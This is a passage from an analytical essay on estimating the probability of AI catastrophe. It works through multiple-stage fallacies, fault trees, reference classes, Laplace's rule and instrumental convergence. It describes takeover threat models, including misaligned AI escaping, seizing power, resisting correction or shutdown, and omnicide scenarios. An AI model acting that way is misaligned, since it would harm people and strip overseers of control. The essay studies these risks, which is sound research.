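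He anticipated the reply that this is the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. He agrees that the entries are correlated, since a civilization competent enough to solve one of these problems will probably do better on the others. Survival is therefore more likely than the product suggests, and adding entries can't push it below the chance that he has misjudged humanity's competence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that people handle AI so well that each entry has a 99% chance of going right. Then the chance of survival is at least 10% × 0.99¹⁶, or 8.5%, even if survival is impossible in every other case. So his confidence depends much less on the length of the list than on his judgment that humanity won't suddenly become far more competent about AI than it is about everything else. He cites the US government's poor response to COVID-19, which is some evidence for this, but one pandemic can't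 justify much precision.

Soares concedes that not all sixteen entries on his list are strictly necessary, because some can substitute for others. For example, a very good technical solution might rescue a badly run team. The list also omits the assumption that a misaligned AGI would defeat humanity once it escaped. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report gave disempowerment only a 5% chance, even assuming that power-seeking AI systems had caused over $1 trillion of damage. Soares may be right and the superforecasters wrong, but because he doesn't list this assumption, readers can't tell how much of his 90% depends on it.

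Eli Lifland made a related complaint in his review of the same report. He thinks people should ask how humanity can reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely and stays that way, much as players of strategy board games look for positions from which they would probably win. An intermediate goal might be an agreement among the main developers to slow down, while safe and weaker AI systems police the dangerous ones. Lifland worried that Carlsmith's wording leads readers to picture one system, or one group of systems, trying to take over. They may forget that every developer, including those who arrive later, has to avoid releasing such a system. Someone who considers all those developers might be justified in giving some steps in Carlsmith's argument probabilities near 100%, which would look overconfident to someone considering a single system.

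Carlsmith replied that asking about a good future brings in too many other issues, such as people misusing well-behaved AI, or a future that is merely mediocre. He agreed that the chance of reaching a state where nobody deploys disempowering systems is important. Lifland's question seems better for deciding what to work toward. Its condition is also harder to meet than Carlsmith's, since the world can reach 2070 without a catastrophe and still not be in a lasting safe state.

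### The same question written two ways

Logic doesn't favor either form. One of *De Morgan's laws* says that "not (A or B)" means the same as "not A and not B". If R₁ to Rₙ are all the routes to catastrophe, then:

P(R₁ or R₂ or … or Rₙ) = 1 − P(not R₁ and not R₂ and … and not Rₙ)

A disjunctive argument for doom, in which any one of several routes is enough, is by definition equivalent to a conjunctive argument for survival, in which every one of those routes must be avoided. Carlsmith's conjunctive case for doom can likewise be rewritten as a disjunctive case for safety, with six routes whose probabilities add up to 94.9%.

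Calling AI risk disjunctive, meaning that any one of several routes could lead to catastrophe, isn't enough to show that the risk is high. Ten routes at 0.1% each still leave catastrophe unlikely, just as ten steps that must all happen are very likely to do so if each has a 99% probability. The total depends on the individual probabilities and how they depend on one another. The framing still affects what people picture and which figures feel immodest. A careful estimator can count the routes to catastrophe and the routes to safety separately, then investigate if the two totals don't add up to 100%.

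### Ten routes at 5% each

Suppose somebody lists ten routes to catastrophe and gives each a 5% chance. The total depends on how the routes overlap.

| Relation between the routes | Calculation | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No two can both happen | 10 × 5% | 50% |
| Independent | 1 − 0.95¹⁰ | 40% |
| All happen or none does | 5% | 5% |

The probability that at least one route occurs can't be lower than the probability of the likeliest route or higher than the sum of all the routes' probabilities. If each route has a 5% probability, adding up 25 of them gives 125%, which is obviously a mistake. Adding up ten gives 50%, and a reader can't tell from that figure that the same mistake was made.

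A motivated pessimist can inflate a risk estimate by repeatedly dividing the routes to catastrophe, just as a motivated skeptic can use the multiple-stage fallacy to shrink one by adding steps. A person who feels that 1% sounds dismissive may assign each route 5% instead, which raises the total risk from 9.6% to 40% over ten independent routes. Overlapping routes inflate the total further because the same event is counted more than once. "Terrorists release an engineered virus", "AI helps an amateur make a weapon" and "safeguards on biology models fail" look like three routes, but one attack could satisfy all of them.

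An estimator can add the probabilities of the routes if each one is the probability that its route causes the catastrophe *first*, because only one route can be first. But each 5% must then allow for the chance that another route causes the catastrophe earlier. People usually judge a scenario as if it were the only danger, and probabilities judged that way add up to too much.

### Four survival stories

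In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne calculate a probability of doom by listing the ways humanity could survive. Their two premises are that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. In each of their four stories, one of these premises is false.

In a *technical plateau*, scientific barriers stop anyone from building AI powerful enough to threaten humanity. The main objection is that recent progress has been fast. The philosophers add that even without superintelligence, millions of human-level AIs could be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and the weapons systems. In a *cultural plateau*, humanity bans the dangerous research. Rivals in a race would have to agree to the ban, and it would have to last.

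*Alignment* here means that powerful AI systems exist but their goals keep them from destroying us. Indifference to humanity would be enough, though indifferent systems might still compete with people for resources or resist human control. In *oversight*, some systems have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them. This is hard because every safeguard, whether a human supervisor or a shutdown switch, sometimes fails.

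The stories work like four layers of protection, and doom occurs only if all of them fail. To find its probability, an estimator multiplies the chance that the technical plateau fails by the chance that the cultural plateau fails given that, and continues in the same way through alignment and oversight. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this with several imaginary estimators. Each percentage below is the chance that a story succeeds if those above it have failed.

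| Story | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Humanity destroyed** | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

For the alignment fan, for example, the probability of doom is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 21.6%. Another character gives each story a probability between 5% and 25%, so the probability of doom is between 32% and 81%. (The paper gives 24% as the lower figure, but 0.75⁴ is 32%.) The pessimist's probability of doom is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. The paper gives this as the ratio between their chances of survival, but those differ only by a factor of about three.

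The people in the table are hypothetical, so it isn't evidence that doom is likely. The philosophers then argue that the objections to each story rule out the strong optimist's position and that the risk is at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance still leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To put the risk of doom below 5%, they must be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight will then work. This is a fair challenge to anyone who calls the risk negligible without saying which story they are relying on, but it doesn't show that 75% confidence is unreasonable.

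The figures also cover a few thousand years, and they count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as well as extinction. A constant risk of 0.01% a year comes to 26% over 3,000 years but only 0.1% over a decade. The moderate optimist's 6.25% is therefore a very different claim from Hubinger's 10% for the next ten years.

### Stories nobody listed

Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, replied in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*. He admires the method but thinks it tends to overestimate the risk, because humanity might survive in a way that isn't on the list. His example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, most of them misaligned and outside human control. No single system can take over because the others would stop it, which is much the same reason that no individual human has ever destroyed humanity.

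Cappelen and colleagues had mentioned this possibility and classified it as oversight. Dung thinks this fits poorly, since they define oversight as *people* detecting and disabling dangerous systems. But his main point holds even if the classification is right. If the estimator wasn't thinking of such worlds when choosing a number for oversight, that number is too low and the resulting probability of doom is too high. Dung thinks adding a fifth story called "anything else" doesn't help either, because nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they haven't imagined.

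That last step seems too strong. Leaving out the fifth story in effect gives it a probability of zero, which is harder to defend than a rough guess. If unlisted stories would save humanity in 20% of the cases where the other four fail, the probability of doom falls by a fifth, from 6.25% to 5% for the moderate optimist and from 66% to 52% for the pessimist. To halve the risk, unlisted stories would have to save humanity in half of those cases. Soares comes close to relying on such stories. According to a summary of his replies in his *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, most of his hope for the future comes from surprises he hasn't thought of.

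Dung himself says that the same complaint applies to unlisted routes to catastrophe. An argument based on particular ways AI could destroy humanity will miss some, so it tends to underestimate the risk. Soares's 77% left out catastrophes that don't quite fit Carlsmith's premises, chiefly ones where somebody deploys a dangerous system by accident. Lifland gave the six steps 30% but expected to put AI-caused existential catastrophe of any kind at 35% to 40%. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report the same worry from a workshop of 22 experts, who thought that many current risk models may give only lower bounds. They add that a lower bound can help people compare safety measures but is a poor basis for declaring a system safe.

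Missing some routes to catastrophe changes small estimates the most, proportionally. If someone estimates a 5% chance of catastrophe but has missed routes that would cause it in 5% of the worlds that otherwise survive, the total becomes 9.75%, nearly double. The same omission raises a 66% estimate only to about 68%.

Dung proposes using both methods together, with the destruction stories giving a lower bound on the probability of doom and the survival stories an upper bound. If the lower bound is higher than the upper one, at least one estimate must be wrong. This check is quick and useful, but the bounds only allow for missing stories, not for wrong probabilities assigned to the listed ones. For example, someone who puts the chance of survival through alignment at 50% may have forgotten that an obedient system could follow a mass murderer's orders, and then the supposed upper bound is too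 low.

### Attempts at a complete list

One way to avoid missing a route is to build categories that cover every case by definition. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) does this for "omnicide", events in which all or almost all humans die. It sorts these events into five categories, based on whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who, and gives a story for each.

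| Category | Illustrative story |
|---|---|
| Nobody intends to kill | Machines come to dominate the economy, solar panels and other infrastructure replace farmland, and people starve |
| States | Drone fleets with hard-coded "red lines" escalate a border conflict into a world war |
| Institutions | A robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen |
| Individuals | Terrorists rehearse a global attack in a simulated world, then carry it out |
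| AI systems | An AI obtains a copy of an AGI, takes power, and later uses the biosphere as raw material |

Every omnicide fits at least one of the five categories, and a rule assigns each event to the earliest category it fits, so an estimator could add the five probabilities without counting any event twice. Critch and Tsimerman don't supply any probabilities, since they wrote the stories to answer people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone.

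The list is complete only for killing. By design, it excludes extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, and a permanent loss of control in which people stay alive is outside its subject. Dung's objection also applies here. "Nobody intends to kill" logically includes every possible accident, but a person asked for its probability will think of starvation and pollution because those are in the story, so their estimate can miss other accidents that the category includes.

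Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes AI existential catastrophes by how they unfold. A *decisive* catastrophe is abrupt, as when a superintelligent system seizes control. An *accumulative* one builds up from smaller disruptions that weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Her example is set in 2040, when AI-driven manipulation, security threats, mass surveillance, unemployment and the loss of rights worsen one another. None of these would be an existential catastrophe alone, so an estimator who listed only routes that could each cause one independently would omit them all.

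Shared causes lower the total chance of disaster when any one route is enough, but raise it when several things must go wrong at once. Suppose a society faces five disruptions, each with a 30% chance, and collapses if at least four of them happen. The chance of collapse is 3.1% if the disruptions are independent, but 30% if they all come from one cause and occur together.

The decisive and accumulative categories don't cover every catastrophe either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes people handing over decisions to AI until they can no longer take them back. That can happen slowly and without a final collapse, so it fits neither of Kasirzadeh's definitions.

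A list of routes can also mislead people about how to reduce the risk. Blocking a 5% route may lower the total risk by less than that route contributes, because the same measure may open another route. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a blog post, gives the example of restricting powerful AI to governments and trusted companies, which could make misuse harder but would also concentrate power. Cappelen and colleagues raise a more uncomfortable case, in which preventing a medium-sized AI accident removes the shock that would have led to a ban.

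### How AND and OR combine in a fault tree

Realistic arguments about AI need both kinds of logic, since there are several routes and each has several steps. Engineers handle this with a *fault tree*, a diagram with the disaster at the top and its possible causes branching out below. An AND gate passes a failure upward only if everything beneath it happens, and an OR gate does so if anything beneath it happens. As Jackson and colleagues recount, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large application of the method to a complex system. For independent events, the rules are:

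P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

The subtraction in the OR rule removes the cases where both events happen, which the sum has counted twice.

This small tree uses invented numbers. A catastrophe needs a powerful AI system to attempt mass harm AND people to fail to contain it. A system might make the attempt because it is misaligned (20%) OR because a person orders it to (10%). The OR gate gives 20% + 10% − 2% = 28%. If containment fails 25% of the time, the AND gate gives 28% × 25% = 7%.

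*Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) describes how analysts reduce a tree to its *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of failures that can cause the disaster. This tree has two, misalignment with failed containment and misuse with failed containment. Failed containment is in both, which a plain list of routes wouldn't show. Halving the chance that containment fails would cut the risk to 3.5%, while eliminating misuse entirely would only cut it to 5%.

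Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a much larger tree for an AI that improves itself until it can take over the world. Near the top, an AND gate joins six conditions: superintelligence is possible, somebody builds the AI that starts the process, containment fails, human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail, it does not make its own goals safe, and nothing deters it. Further down, OR gates show alternative routes. For instance, someone could build the first AI by designing a new kind of mind or by copying a human brain, and copying a brain has its own AND gate for scanning, translating and simulating it. Several branches end in a box for "other" causes, which shows where the tree is incomplete.

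Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities, because too many would have been guesses. Where they couldn't tell whether one failed safety measure would be enough for disaster or whether several had to fail, they drew a gate marked "AND/OR?". Marking this uncertainty is worth copying, because the choice of gate can affect the result more than the input probabilities do. Two independent failures at 50% each give 25% through an AND gate and 75% through an OR gate. Barrett and Baum suggest giving each possible gate a probability. With even odds between the two, the answer here would be 50%.

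The weakest assumption in such a tree is usually that its inputs are independent. Jackson and colleagues say that most current AI risk models assume independence and that this is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at evading detection. Modeling these connections properly takes a lot of work, since five inputs have ten pairs that might be related and ten inputs have 45.

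Suppose thirty projects each build a powerful AI system, and each has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The argument about any one project is conjunctive, because its system has to be misaligned, get access to the outside world and be strong enough to win, but the argument about all thirty is disjunctive, because a catastrophe from any one of them is enough. If the thirty risks are independent, the overall chance is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%, so someone can be relaxed about any particular project and still be alarmed about the future.

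Now suppose that all thirty use the same safety method. There is a 10% chance that it has a serious flaw, in which case each project has a 20% chance of disaster, and otherwise they are all safe. Each project alone still has a 2% risk, but the overall risk is just under 10%. The overall risk can't exceed 10% however many projects there are, because a disaster can happen only if the method is flawed.

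Past successes are also stronger evidence of safety when the projects could all fail for the same reason. If the first five finish safely, the chance that the method is flawed falls from 10% to 3.5%, and the risk from the sixth project falls from 2% to 0.7%. If the risks were independent, five successes would not change the estimated risk from the sixth. Past successes are weaker evidence if later systems are much more capable, because the method may have a flaw that only a stronger system would expose. Anyone who multiplies a small risk by many projects therefore has to explain how much the projects have in common, and citing a run of safe projects requires explaining why the next one resembles them.

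## Choosing past cases to compare with

Anyone who cites a run of safe AI projects as a reason to expect another is forecasting from past cases. This approach can also replace lists of steps and routes. The forecaster picks a set of similar cases, the *reference class*, and counts how often the outcome occurred in it to get a *base rate*. Forecasters call this the *outside view*, and a forecast built from a causal account of the particular case an *inside view*. Good evidence supports the outside view for forecasts about homework and railways, but for AI it can give almost any answer, depending on which past cases the forecaster picks.

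### Where past cases help

In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky argued that people focus on the details of a case, even when they have few, and neglect how similar cases turned out. They blamed this for the *planning fallacy*, the habit of underestimating how long a project will take. A building opens on time only if there are no late deliveries, no strikes and no unusual weather. Each problem is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be substantial. A planner who checks how long similar buildings usually take doesn't have to imagine every problem.

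In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Dan Lovallo describe how Kahneman once made this mistake. In 1976 he was on a team writing a high-school curriculum in Israel, and its members guessed they needed another 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team finished eight years later. In an extract in *McKinsey Quarterly*, Kahneman calls the close match with the expert's range a fluke that shouldn't count as evidence for the method.

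Better evidence comes from experiments that Yudkowsky describes in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). Christmas shoppers who made detailed plans expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and shoppers who gave only a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before. Japanese students expected to finish essays ten days early but finished one day early. They said they had finished similar work one day early in the past, so they would have made a better forecast if they had used that experience.

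Planners of large projects show the same bias. Collins, in *The outside view*, reports that planners typically overestimate demand for rail projects by 51%, and that officials used a database of past projects to adjust estimates for Edinburgh's tram and London's Crossrail. *From Nobel Prize to project management* reports that the American Planning Association recommended this method in 2005. That recommendation doesn't show that the method is accurate, and Kahneman and Tversky admitted that nobody had systematically evaluated their own procedure.

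Base rates also help correct people who assume that a middling estimate is a modest one. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, imagines asking a friend for the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years. The friend knows little about volcanoes, thinks 1% would sound overconfident, and says 5%. That is about 700 times the scientific estimate of 1 in 14,000.

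Kahneman and Tversky didn't want forecasters to ignore the details of a case. They wanted them to start from the class average and move toward their own impression only as far as such impressions had proved reliable:

forecast = class average + r × (impression − class average)

Suppose similar novels sell 8,000 copies on average, an editor's impression of a new one suggests 40,000, and the correlation between past impressions and results is 0.3. The forecast moves 0.3 of the way from the average to the impression, which gives 17,600. For AI catastrophe, nobody can measure that correlation, and people also dispute the class average. Kahneman and Tversky anticipated this problem. They wrote that long-term forecasts always lack directly relevant past data, and gave the date of a cure for leukemia as a problem with little or none. They also noted that a wide class supplies more cases but may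 mix things that aren't comparable, while a narrow class fits better but may not contain the range of possible outcomes.

### The classes people use for AI

The most dismissive comparison is with failed predictions of doom. A user called taw on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, put belief in a coming machine superintelligence in the same class as every other belief in "a new world, be it good or evil". By taw's count, none of these has come true. The economist Robin Hanson makes a milder version of the comparison in *AI Risk Again* (2023). He says that fears of machines soon taking all the jobs have flared up about every three decades since at least the 1930s, each time after impressive demonstrations, and were always wrong. The track record of people who gave such warnings is a good reason to discount a warning based only on alarm. It counts for much less against a warning based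 on test results, which the earlier predictions of doom didn't have.

Others compare AI with new technologies in general. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand* says that people predicted harm from hundreds or thousands of technologies and that nearly all the predictions were exaggerated. Another commenter asked for the list, which nobody supplied, and pointed out that people have also wrongly predicted that technologies would make things better or change nothing.

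Hanson (2023), in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, instead considers how common certain features are among technologies. He says it is rare for progress to come in one very large step, for a technology to improve abilities broadly, and for a single project to keep a powerful technology secret for long. He told AI Impacts, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that most innovation is "lots of little things". A scenario in which one AI suddenly takes over needs all three features, among other things, and he puts its probability at much less than 1%. But his estimate multiplies the probabilities of steps, so it has the weaknesses of that method. For example, the steps may be linked, since a company that made one enormous advance would have an unusually strong reason to keep it secret. The comparison with older technologies is weakest where AI systems act for themselves. Hanson wrote in March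 2023 that chatbots were especially unlike the agents people feared, but companies now sell AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own.

Industrial accidents suggest a rate close to zero, because none has killed anything like 10% of humanity. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that no suitable class exists, and they mention mass-death accidents as one that people have tried. A forecaster could extrapolate from small accidents to enormous ones. titotal shows the difficulty of this using terrorism, which has much better data. Researchers cataloged over 13,000 attacks across 50 years and found a *power law*, meaning that each tenfold rise in deaths divides the frequency by a fixed factor. Extending this pattern to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism in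 the next 50 years.

titotal advises readers not to take that number very seriously. The attacks cover three orders of magnitude in deaths, and the extrapolation covers another seven. The exponent of the power law also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period, and across seven orders of magnitude this changes the answer by a factor of 10^(7 × 1.5), or about 30 billion. AI has caused too few deaths for anyone to fit a line at all. Accidents also differ from the feared event in their causes, because a leaking chemical plant doesn't work against the people trying to contain it.

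The comparison with displaced species gives the highest rate. A commenter in the same LessWrong discussion points out that a few thousand early humans in East Africa gave rise to a species that took over the world, and that the other hominids are gone except for some shared genes. The extinction rate is near 100% among humanity's closest relatives but far lower among all animals, since most species that live alongside humans have survived. The cases also differ because Neanderthals didn't design humans, test them or decide how many to make, as people do with AI.

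Conquests are a similar comparison within one species. In 2020 Kokotajlo used Cortés and Pizarro, who overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires with a few hundred Spaniards and many local allies, as precedents for an AI takeover. Successful conquests show that a small force can win, but they don't show how often one does, because the failed expeditions aren't in the sample. Even with the full history, people could disagree about what to infer from it. When Hanson called past contacts between peoples the obvious guide to meeting aliens, Yudkowsky asked why one shouldn't extrapolate a trend toward more peaceful contact as technology improves. Conquistadors also arrived with their own ships and aims, while AI systems start out on computers that people own.

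Hanson prefers to compare AI with past economic transitions. By his figures, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, farming societies doubled every 860 years, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Growth therefore sped up by factors of about 150, 270 and 57. Another speed-up in that range would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. In 2008, in an exchange later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he used ideas from the study of economic growth to argue that a single AI was unlikely to jump from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance below 1% and took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%.

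Three jumps are a very small sample, as a commenter on LessWrong objected, and economists disagree about what they show. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* says that the modern speed-up could be a new mode of growth or part of a continuous acceleration. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports that the economist Charles Jones expects AI to add only modestly to growth in the medium term, even if its capabilities keep rising very fast. None of this is directly about catastrophe, but Hanson says that in past transitions large parts of the world grew together and no tiny part suddenly exterminated the rest. The other hominids are a possible counterexample, unless "suddenly" excludes anything that takes thousands of years.

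Hanson also compares AI systems with large organizations, which are already far more capable than any individual. People mostly keep these organizations under control, though leaders take some of the gains for themselves, and Hanson thinks humans could tolerate losing two to four times as much to AI. But companies are hard to run partly because their employees want different things. Another LessWrong commenter notes that training can adjust every part of a neural network toward one objective, which no chief executive can do to a workforce.

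### The rule of succession

Several of these classes contain no catastrophes, but that doesn't justify a forecast of 0%. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what to expect after n cases without an event. His *rule of succession* assumes that every possible rate p, from 0 to 1, was equally likely before anyone looked. The chance of n cases without the event is (1−p)ⁿ, so the chance that the next case has it is:

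∫p(1−p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫(1−p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n+2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. If the event has happened s times in n cases, the answer is (s+1)/(n+2). The table applies this rule to AI, where the event is a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people. The counts of 20 and 1,000 are illustrative.

| AI is the next case after | Past cases | Catastrophes | Chance for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technologies in general | 1,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
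| Technologies that people feared | 20 | 0 | 4.5% |
| Economic transitions | 3 | 0 | 20% |
| Machines that can design their own successors | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Two people can agree on every fact about AI and still estimate 4.5% and 0.1%, a 45-fold difference, because one compares AI with 20 feared technologies and the other with 1,000 technologies of every kind. The 50% in the last row contains no information, since it is just the average of the rates that the rule assumed at the start.

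That assumption is doubtful, because few people would give even odds to a new kind of machine killing a tenth of humanity before they had seen any machines. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1 and gives a probability of 0.5/(n+1) after n cases without the event. The estimates become 2.4% for feared technologies and 0.05% for technologies in general. Both are about half as large as before, so the starting assumption matters much less here than the choice of reference class.

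The numbers of cases and catastrophes also depend on how people count. Nuclear weapons and nuclear power could count as one feared technology or two. For economic transitions, anyone who counts the loss of the other hominids as a catastrophe gets (1+1)/(3+2), or 40%, instead of 20%.

### What survivors can learn from surviving

Another problem with records of human survival is an *observer-selection effect*. If an earlier technology had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it, so any living observer will find zero past human extinctions, whether the risks were large or small.

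Suppose someone thinks two theories are equally likely. Under the dangerous theory, each feared technology has a 10% chance of causing extinction, and under the safe theory the chance is 0.1%. The probability of surviving 20 such technologies is then 12% under the dangerous theory and 98% under the safe one. If survival counts as ordinary evidence, it raises the probability of the safe theory from 50% to 89% and lowers the average risk from the next technology from about 5% to 1.2%. If an observer can learn nothing from having survived, the risk stays at about 5%.

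Philosophers disagree about which calculation is right. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but it still seems sensible to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. If Leslie is right, human survival is some evidence of safety. If he is wrong, people are left with the estimates of the risk they held before looking at the record, and have no reason to raise them.

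The effect also applies only to disasters that leave nobody to record them. If a technology had killed 10% of humanity, historians would know. None has, which is reasonable evidence that catastrophes on that scale are unlikely. It is usually evidence against extinction too, because most dangers that could kill everyone would sometimes kill fewer people first. The exception is a danger that kills either everyone or almost no one, such as the sudden AI takeover that worries Yudkowsky. People who set aside the historical record for this reason need to explain why smaller disasters wouldn't come first.

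### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky complains that people use reference classes to end discussions. In 2008 Hanson warned readers to expect excuses for why the next transition would be an exception, and suggested that people like inside views because these let them show off inside knowledge. Yudkowsky objected that this treats further argument as a sign of vanity. Ending the discussion early makes sense for forecasts about students and homework, because there are many past cases and they resemble one another as closely as they resemble the next one. But the great transitions in history differ enormously from one another and from AI.

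He called the resulting disputes "reference class tennis." He would himself group self-improving AI with the origin of life and the arrival of human design, and conclude that forecasts of continuity will look absurdly cautious. Whatever happens, somebody can say afterward which past event it resembled. He suspects that people often look for a class that supports a conclusion they already hold.

Hanson replied that he had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments at length and had never claimed that one projection settled the matter. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson doesn't usually try to halt discussion, but stood by his criticism of that post. The charge of halting discussion fits taw better, since a success rate of 0% leaves nothing to discuss.

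Hanson defends his approach more broadly by arguing that all reasoning about new things ignores some details, so we have to choose which ones. A hammer's weight matters when we carry it, but its color matters more if we hang it on a wall as decoration. He trusts concepts from the study of economic growth because many researchers have tested them on many events, whereas new theories are easy to invent. He thinks people should test a theory where data are plentiful before they apply it to the distant future. He compares predictions of explosive AI growth to start-up plans that forecast tiny sales followed by billions. Founders can always find a model that produces such a forecast, but investors know how rarely it comes true.

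Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have predicted human intelligence using only concepts tested before it existed. Hanson admitted that some observers might not have had enough evidence to make a decent forecast. He also gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that his series of growth modes wouldn't continue roughly as before. Both concessions limit what his method can establish. There is some reason to trust growth economics on how fast economies grow, but nobody has tested it on whether a new kind of agent destroys the existing ones. His historical series is therefore better evidence for a forecast of doubling times than for a probability below 1% of a sudden takeover.

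*Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021) recommends dropping the term "outside view" and naming the specific method instead. Kokotajlo had heard people apply the term to extrapolating trends, averaging several methods, correcting for bias, deferring to a crowd, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He roughly estimates that only 20% of uses involved a reference class. Evidence from planning studies supports reference classes, but people treat it as support for the other methods too. Kokotajlo reserves "analogy" for comparisons that rest on few cases or weak similarities, as nearly all comparisons used for AI do.

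One reviewer replied that people also misuse "truth" and "capitalism", and that the distinction had often improved the reviewer's own forecasts. The reviewer's milder advice was to ask people what they mean. Kokotajlo called this very sensible but kept his own recommendation. The milder advice is enough for judging a claim about AI. If someone says catastrophe is unlikely "on the outside view", a reader should ask for the list of cases.

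### Using several classes at once

Naming several classes of past cases before computing any rates makes it harder for a forecaster to pick one because of the answer it gives. At least one should be a class that an opponent would choose. The forecaster also needs a written rule for what belongs in each class, so that nobody can add or drop cases after seeing the result.

Anyone who compares AI with past cases should then explain why the causes of those outcomes would also apply to AI. Past technologies did little harm on a global scale partly because they acted only when people used them, their accidents stayed local, and engineers could fix them after a failure. Someone who expects all of this to remain true of AI has good grounds for giving the class of past technologies a lot of weight, but someone who expects AI systems to act for themselves, copy themselves and resist correction should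 give it less.

The weights are then the forecaster's probabilities that each class is the right guide, and in this example they are invented. The hominid rate is based on three human species that disappeared as modern humans spread: the Neanderthals, the Denisovans and *Homo floresiensis*. Laplace's rule gives a rate of (3+1)/(3+2), or 80%.

| Reference class | Rate | Weight | Rate × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
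| Technologies in general | 0.1% | 30% | 0.03% |
| Feared technologies | 4.5% | 40% | 1.8% |
| Economic transitions | 20% | 20% | 4.0% |
| Displaced hominids | 80% | 10% | 8.0% |
| **Weighted average** | | | **13.8%** |

Reporting only "about 14%" would hide that the classes range from 0.1% to 80%, and that more than half of the total comes from the hominid class, which has a weight of only 10%. Halving that weight, and sharing the difference among the other classes in proportion, lowers the result to about 10%. Removing the class lowers it to 6.5%. A critic should therefore start by asking why hominids get 10%. That question can't be answered by counting more past cases, because the weight depends on whether AI systems would come to compete with people as modern humans competed with Neanderthals, and only a causal argument can address that.

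## How far to trust a detailed causal argument

People who are very confident that AI will cause a catastrophe, or that it won't, usually rely on a causal argument rather than on past cases. A prominent argument for high risk is that almost any goal gives a capable AI system reasons to gain power, and that training will probably give it a bad goal. A prominent argument for low risk is that developers have far more control over an AI system's motives than anyone has over a person's. Critics have found serious gaps in both, and even someone who sees no gap should allow for one that nobody has found.

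### Why most goals might reward power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement of *instrumental convergence* in 2012, which is the idea that some things, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, help with so many goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. For example, an AI system whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi could calculate more of them if it had more computers and if no one switched it off.

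A tendency to seek power doesn't by itself imply a catastrophe. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025), the argument also needs three premises: high intelligence is compatible with bad goals; developers can't be confident, before they deploy a system, that they have trained out its tendency to seek power; and a superhuman system that seeks power would be disastrous for people, because of how it gains power or what it does afterward.

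Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that most goals favor seeking power. The best-known theorem, published by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, compares how many options different choices leave open. In a simplified version, an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If nobody knows anything about the agent's goals, each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be its favorite, so staying on is best for 90% of possible goals. If staying on offers n outcomes, the share is n/(n+1), which approaches 100% as n grows.

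In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that keeping options open is very different from disempowering humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A catastrophe requires agents that want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would permanently disempower everyone to get it.

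He also shows that the theorem's result depends on how people describe the options. Suppose designers add "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most goals favor going there, so developers could make AI systems safe just by telling them about it. If that seems implausible because a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting as much the same, then the fact that shutdown is only one state is also weak evidence about real agents.

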